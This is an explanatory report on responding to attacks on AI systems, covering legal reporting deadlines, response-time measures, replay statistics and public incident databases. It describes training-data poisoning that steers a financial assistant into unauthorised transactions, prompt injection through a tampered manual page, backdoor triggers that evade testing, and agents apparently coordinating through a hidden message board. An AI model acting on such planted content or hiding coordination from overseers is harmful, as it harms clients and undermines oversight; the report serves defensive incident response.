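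In the United States, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The table shows the legal position as of December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national authority or the EU's AI Office | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
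| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Signatories with the most capable models, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 after a death; 15 for other serious harm | Already applies |
| NIS2 (essential and important services) | Energy companies, hospitals, cloud providers and others, to a national authority | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | Already applies |
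| DORA (finance) | Banks, investment firms and others, to their supervisor | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, normally within 24 hours of discovery; update 72 hours later; final report a month after that | Already applies |
| GDPR | The organisation that decides how personal data is used, to a data-protection authority | 72 hours | Already applies |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Already applies |
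| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) to report serious incidents without undue delay, even if the provider has not signed the voluntary code of practice. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover these models.

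Article 73 also bars a provider, while investigating, from altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes before it has informed the authorities. A team that deletes the false page before taking notes might have trouble complying. It should have little trouble if it first copies the model, documents and settings.

The amended Act also divides reports between authorities. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office, while a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model will normally report to a national authority. A single poisoned model could therefore lead to one report to the AI Office and a dozen to authorities in different countries. The AI Office must forward the reports it receives to the authority in the provider's country, but an official in another country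 might still treat a local report as an isolated case.

The AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system it supervises and to retain the relevant data and documents. Customers have no such power, so a complaint to the AI Office may be their best option if a provider threatens to delete evidence.

### One incident and its deadlines

Several of the rules could apply to the financial adviser in the constructed poisoning case. Suppose the adviser is an investment firm in the EU, and the model provider is a large Californian developer that has signed the code of practice. The firm discovers the unauthorised transaction at 09:00 on Monday 11 January 2027.

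DORA applies first. The firm has to decide whether the incident is major, using criteria such as the number of clients affected, the duration and the money lost. If it classifies the incident as major at 14:00 on Monday, its first report is due by 18:00. If it reports then, an update is due by 18:00 on Thursday, and the final report is due a month after the update. Nobody will know on Monday evening whether the cause is a poisoned model, so the firm should describe what the assistant did and list the causes it is still considering.

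The firm doesn't also have to report under NIS2, because DORA replaces it for financial firms. The GDPR deadline would be 09:00 on Thursday if someone had disclosed, lost or altered personal data, but the scenario gives no sign of that. Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply yet, and it probably won't apply here even after December 2027, because investment advice is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A&O Shearman explains that, for high-risk systems in finance, only incidents involving fundamental rights will need an additional report under the Act.

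The model provider's duty to report is less clear. Suppose the firm sends the provider the suspicious conversations on Wednesday 13 January, and the provider's engineers trace the steering to planted training examples a week later. If the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the code allows five days from when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadline could be 18 January, counting from when it received the conversations, or 25 January, counting from when its engineers found the cause. The code covers reasonable suspicion as well as proof, so the earlier date is safer. The provider might also argue that the code does not cover this fine-tuned model.

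Neither California's law nor New York's is likely to require a report. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and one fraudulent transaction falls far short of that. New York's law is also aimed at catastrophic risks.

The firm therefore has to report within hours, even though it cannot see the model's weights or training data. The provider can see them, but it has days to report or may not have to report at all. The firm's contract should require the provider to share its findings as soon as they exist, so that the firm can include them in its update.

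The boiler incident would trigger even fewer of these rules, although it could kill someone. If the cause is a false page and no personal data has leaked, which rules apply depends mainly on whether the assistant is a high-risk system. The amended Act's definition of a safety component includes AI whose failure would endanger health, but excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance. A website assistant is probably not part of the boiler, although a lawyer could argue that it is a safety component because its failure would endanger health. The duty for such products would not begin until August 2028.

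General product-safety law may require a warning sooner. In any case, the boiler maker should warn its customers the same day, before it knows the cause. Visitors to its website do not log in, so it can't telephone those who received the advice and would have to e-mail every registered owner, put a notice on the site and tell its repair staff to ask about alarms.

### Voluntary sharing

A legally required report goes to an authority, which may not pass the technical details on to other companies at risk. CISA wrote its playbook partly to help share those details in the United States. A company can tell the agency about an incident or a weakness and use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit who else may see the information. The protocol's labels range from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. CISA can then combine reports from several companies and warn others.

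Companies that share information this way have relied on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, so a company should check that the act is in force before relying on it.

The largest model providers have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, its member companies announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could be particularly valuable for dealing with poisoning, because developers collect text from many of the same websites. If one developer finds planted documents, the others can search their own training data for the same pages, which no outsider could do for them. But the agreement covers only members, so the software firm and the boiler maker would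 learn of a discovery only if a member chose to tell them.

Smaller companies can use the information-sharing groups that exist in many industries or the public AI Incident Database. CoSAI recommends describing attacks in STIX, a standard format that security software can read. It also notes that privacy law discourages sharing because companies have to remove personal data first. This should be manageable for a prompt injection, since other companies need the attacker's text, where it was hidden and what the assistant did in response, but not the customer's side of the conversation. The company should limit who sees the attacker's text until its suppliers have a fix, because anyone who reads it can copy the attack.

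An attacker can reword the text of an attack in seconds but needs longer to change its route. If the attacker used a contractor's password to edit page 212 of a manufacturer's manual, the most urgent warning should go to the other manufacturers whose manuals that contractor maintains, and the contractor has a list of them.

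## Measuring the response

A contract that promises an answer within a day is of little use unless somebody records when the question was sent and when a usable answer arrived. Security teams already measure similar intervals, most commonly time to detect, time to contain and time to recover, and usually average them over a year's incidents. In an attack on an AI system, it is often unclear when each of these intervals starts or ends.

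### Where the usual measures become unclear

Time to detect is the time from the start of a compromise to its discovery. In the constructed poisoning case of the financial adviser, suppose someone planted the bad training examples on 1 March, the provider released the model on 1 June, the assistant first steered a client on 10 August, and the firm noticed on 1 September. The time to detect is 184, 92 or 22 days, depending on which start the firm chooses. The firm needs the March date, which only the provider can supply, to choose a safe version to restore, and it needs the August date to find the clients who lost money, so it should record both.

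A theft using EchoLeak could have started and finished within a single answer, leaving almost no interval to measure. The flaw lasted for months, but the time Microsoft took to repair it does not measure how long containing an attack takes.

Discovery can be just as hard to date. At OpenAI, discovery could mean the first sighting of the agents' message board in late May, the alert on 27 June, or the link to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July.

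Time to contain ends when the attack can no longer spread. Responders may misjudge that moment, as OpenAI did when it overlooked one running version of the models it was withdrawing. A containment time should stay provisional until someone has checked every copy.

An AI system can recover partially, whereas a file encrypted by ransomware is either restored or not. A retrained adviser might still steer one client in 1,000, down from one in 20, and the firm might restore the adviser's answers two weeks before its transaction tool. A firm reporting a recovery time therefore needs to name the function restored and the failure rate it has accepted. CoSAI suggests tracking how often a company meets its recovery time objective, the longest outage it has agreed to tolerate. That works for outages, but it doesn't cover a poisoned assistant that stays online.

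Makers of automated defences use the same terms for much shorter periods. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that handles incidents while an agent is working. It measures how long the system takes to confirm an incident, to contain it and repair the damage, and to write a rule against a repeat. According to the paper, these times cover single steps and so are not comparable with figures for whole breaches, which often run to days or months. A vendor's promise of a response in seconds may likewise cover only one step.

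### Measures for a response that spans several companies

The measures in the next table are based on times that at least one company can record. CoSAI's framework names several related measures but gives no formulas, so the last column shows what comes from published guidance and what comes from the cases.

| Measure | Formula | Who can compute it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to declare | Time of declaration − time of first user report | Application provider, using the deployer's complaint records | Adapted from CoSAI's "time-to-detection" |
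| Time to find the faulty layer | Time when responders name the right layer − time of declaration | Company leading the response | The Claude and OpenAI cases |
| Waiting time | Time of a usable answer − time of the question, for each supplier | Company that asked | CoSAI mentions delays from handoffs; the formula comes from the EchoLeak case |
| Reconstructable share | Sessions with a complete record ÷ all sessions in the time window | Application provider | CoSAI's log fields; the ratio comes from the Copilot audit fault |
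| Rollback time | Time when the earlier version serves every request − time of the decision | Company that runs the component | Adapted from CoSAI's recovery targets |
| Users affected | Number of different users with at least one bad answer | Application provider | CoSAI tells responders to identify affected users |
| Actions affected | Harmful actions taken, and how many of them staff have reversed | Application provider and deployer | The cases involving agents |

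The boiler case, with some invented times, shows how the measures fit together. The first complaint arrives at 08:00 on Monday, and the software firm declares an incident at 11:30. At noon it sends questions to both suppliers, and the cloud provider answers at 15:00. The firm identifies the manuals as the faulty layer at 15:30 and decides at 15:40 to restore a saved copy, which serves every request by 16:00. The model provider answers at 10:00 on Tuesday.

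The firm took three and a half hours to declare the incident, four more to find the layer at fault and 20 minutes to roll back, so a faster rollback would have saved little time. It waited three hours for one provider's answer and 22 hours for the model provider's. These waits overlapped, so the firm shouldn't add them together. The model provider's slow answer did no harm because the fault was elsewhere, but the firm should still record the delay, since the next fault may be in the model.

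The first user report is the earliest complaint about the same fault, even if the team recognises it only afterwards. If responders first blame the model and later discover the false page, the time to find the layer includes everything up to when they name the page. Neither an automatic receipt nor a reply that the model is normal counts as the end of a wait.

The reconstructable share is the percentage of sessions for which the firm has a complete record: the user's question, the system prompt, the retrieved text as it was at the time, the model version, the answer and any tool calls. The total number of sessions has to come from a source other than the conversation log, because the log may be missing some. If billing records show 5,000 sessions and the log contains 4,000, of which 3,600 are complete, the share is 72%. Using the log's total would give 90%. The firm can estimate the share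 before any incident by trying to rebuild 100 sessions chosen at random.

Counting requests can badly understate how many people an incident affected. Claude's routing fault never misdirected more than 16% of requests in an hour, but it affected about 30% of Claude Code users. Where visitors don't log in, a firm can only count sessions, and it may have to estimate even those from a sample. For example, if customers held 2,000 conversations about alarms and staff found dangerous advice in 40 of 400 chosen at random, then probably between 150 and 250 of the 2,000 contain dangerous advice.

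### How the figures can mislead

A team's average response time can improve because it misses the difficult incidents. Suppose a team handles ten incidents in a year, eight obvious ones that take two hours each and two subtle ones that take 100 hours each. The average is 21.6 hours. The next year it faces the same mix, but its monitoring has got worse and it never notices the two subtle attacks. The average falls to two hours even though both attacks continue. Reports should therefore give the number of incidents and the longest response time beside any average. A better check is to plant harmless test attacks and count how many the team finds.

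Responders can be fast because they act on too little evidence. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders in simulated attacks. GPT-5.2 was the fastest, taking its first containment action after investigating only 27% of the episode. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until 70% and had the lowest rate of wrongful containment. A company that measures time to contain should also count how often responders shut off something that was working properly.

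Some fast detection times are due to luck. A bug in the LiteLLM malware crashed a machine and exposed the attack in about an hour, so that time is a poor guide to how long it normally takes to detect a poisoned package.

Most companies will have too few AI incidents for an average to mean much. A company with two in a year learns more by comparing its response to each one with targets set beforehand and asking why any were missed.

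### How many replays a fix needs

After changing a prompt or retraining a model, responders replay the recorded attack to see whether it still works. If each replay independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n replays fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose that none of 300 replays succeeds. The team can then say with 95% confidence that the true success rate, p, is below about 1%. This limit comes from setting (1 − p)³⁰⁰, the probability of 300 failures in a row, equal to 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of replays gives nearly the same limit and is easier to remember.

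The formula also gives the number of replays needed to see a rare failure. For a failure that occurs in 2% of replays, the team needs 149 replays to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3, rounded up).

| True rate of failure | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one of the 300 replays succeeds, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Whether even 1% is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try. An attacker who sends a malicious e-mail to 500 employees, each with a 1% chance of success, has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

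The team also needs to know how often the attack succeeded before the fix. If it worked only once in 200 attempts, there is about a 22% chance that 300 attempts after the fix would all fail even if the fix did nothing.

Replays are often less independent than they look. Claude's routing was sticky, so 300 messages in one conversation might all have reached the same healthy server, and engineers would have learned little more from them than from a single message. Cached responses also make replays less independent, as does a temperature so low that the model nearly always repeats itself. Each replay should start a new session and use the same settings customers get.

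Even if every replay passes, the result covers only the inputs that the team replayed. A team that didn't know a backdoor's trigger could run 3,000 replays without a failure and never activate the backdoor. If one ordinary question in a million contained the trigger, the team would need to run about three million of them for a 95% chance of including it.

The figures don't cover a changed attack either, because attackers keep whichever wording works rather than choosing one at random. Trying 100 wordings three times each is usually a better use of 300 replays, although it still covers only wordings the testers thought of.

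### What the public records contain

The largest study of responses to AI incidents is *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026), which first appeared in March 2026. It covers 9,705 entries from three public databases, with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted the responses mentioned in each article and sorted them into 32 types. The model found no responses in 2,803 entries, and a formatting fault removed nine more. The percentages in the table are shares of the remaining 6,893 entries.

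| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries collected | 1,200 | 1,478 | 7,027 |
| Entries classified | 1,127 | 1,218 | 4,548 |
| Incident investigation | 482 (43%) | 399 (33%) | 1,369 (30%) |
| Incident reporting | 474 (42%) | 362 (30%) | 1,327 (29%) |
| Courts or law enforcement | 253 (22%) | 269 (22%) | 1,113 (24%) |

Depending on the database, 20% to 25% of classified entries mentioned a restriction, such as switching off a feature. Only 3% to 4% mentioned a denial or a refusal to act, but Popchanovska and colleagues think this is an undercount because articles rarely cover companies that stay silent.

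The labels are usable but rough. When two people labelled 300 entries independently, they chose identical sets of labels for only 81. The model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. But all three had only the category names, without definitions, so their agreement doesn't show that they applied the categories as intended.

For incident response, the bigger limitation is that the data come from news reports about AI failures of every kind, from invented court citations to harmful chatbot advice. They include responses that companies announced, whether or not the companies followed through, but miss unannounced ones, such as an engineer quietly restoring an old model. For example, the technology site CNET told staff one January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. The study doesn't assess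 whether responses worked or how long recovery took, leaving both to future research.

*Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022), from Carnegie Mellon University, compared the fields in three incident databases. One had fields for lives lost and financial cost, but none had a field for the response to an incident. The paper also calls for longer timelines that include retraining and changes to data, because a description of the symptoms rarely reveals the cause.

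*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that an incident database can prevent repeat incidents only as well as its metadata allows. News articles seldom contain that information, so at NIST's May workshop, Turri (2026) proposed collecting it from the people involved, in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*. The US government would oversee a mandatory repository of first-hand reports, engineers could report anonymously, and a register would describe AI systems before any incident occurred. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where a confidential scheme has collected over a million reports from pilots, mechanics and others.

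Companies have a strong reason to resist. An essay from the AI Incident Database points out that they are often best placed to explain a failure, but that documenting a harm can help someone sue them for it. They could start by sharing only the times in the measures above, the type of system and the faulty layer. This would reveal no customer data and little about the product, though a plaintiff could still use a long delay against them.

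### Exercises, surveys and self-assessments

Exercises could supply some of the missing times, and CoSAI recommends measuring response times in technical drills. However, the best-known exercises had other aims. In June 2024, CISA held the US government's first such exercise with industry, which lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency intended its two exercises to identify opportunities to share information and work together.

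*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The exercises covered misuse of a model rather than an attack on one, but an attack could raise similar difficulties. Without agreed thresholds for a crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on whatever the model's developer chose to tell them. Organisers of similar exercises could measure how long participants take to agree on what they are facing and how long they wait for information from the developer.

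A software firm can measure its response with an inexpensive quarterly drill. Someone plants a harmless false page in a test copy of the manuals, then files a complaint about the AI system's resulting answer. The firm records when staff declare an incident, find the page and restore the old copy. It also times each supplier's reply to a question about two real sessions, as agreed with the suppliers in advance.

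Surveys suggest that many organisations lack the means to respond. Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, takes the 72% figure from a study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks and so has an interest in finding gaps. A bank without a way to stop a model has no shutdown time to measure. A switch alone is not enough, because staff may never have tested it or may not know who is allowed to use it.

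Self-assessments have a similar weakness. RAID-AI, a free tool developed by Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu and published in October 2026, lets a company rate its defences against ransomware attacks on AI systems from zero to five. It covers general measures such as recovery and training, as well as AI models, data and tools. The tool neither scans a company's systems nor verifies the scores (Poireault, 2026, *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*). This makes it easy and safe to use, and it may start a useful conversation between security staff and engineers. A team that gives itself a four for recovery can test that score by timing how long it takes to restore a model from backup.
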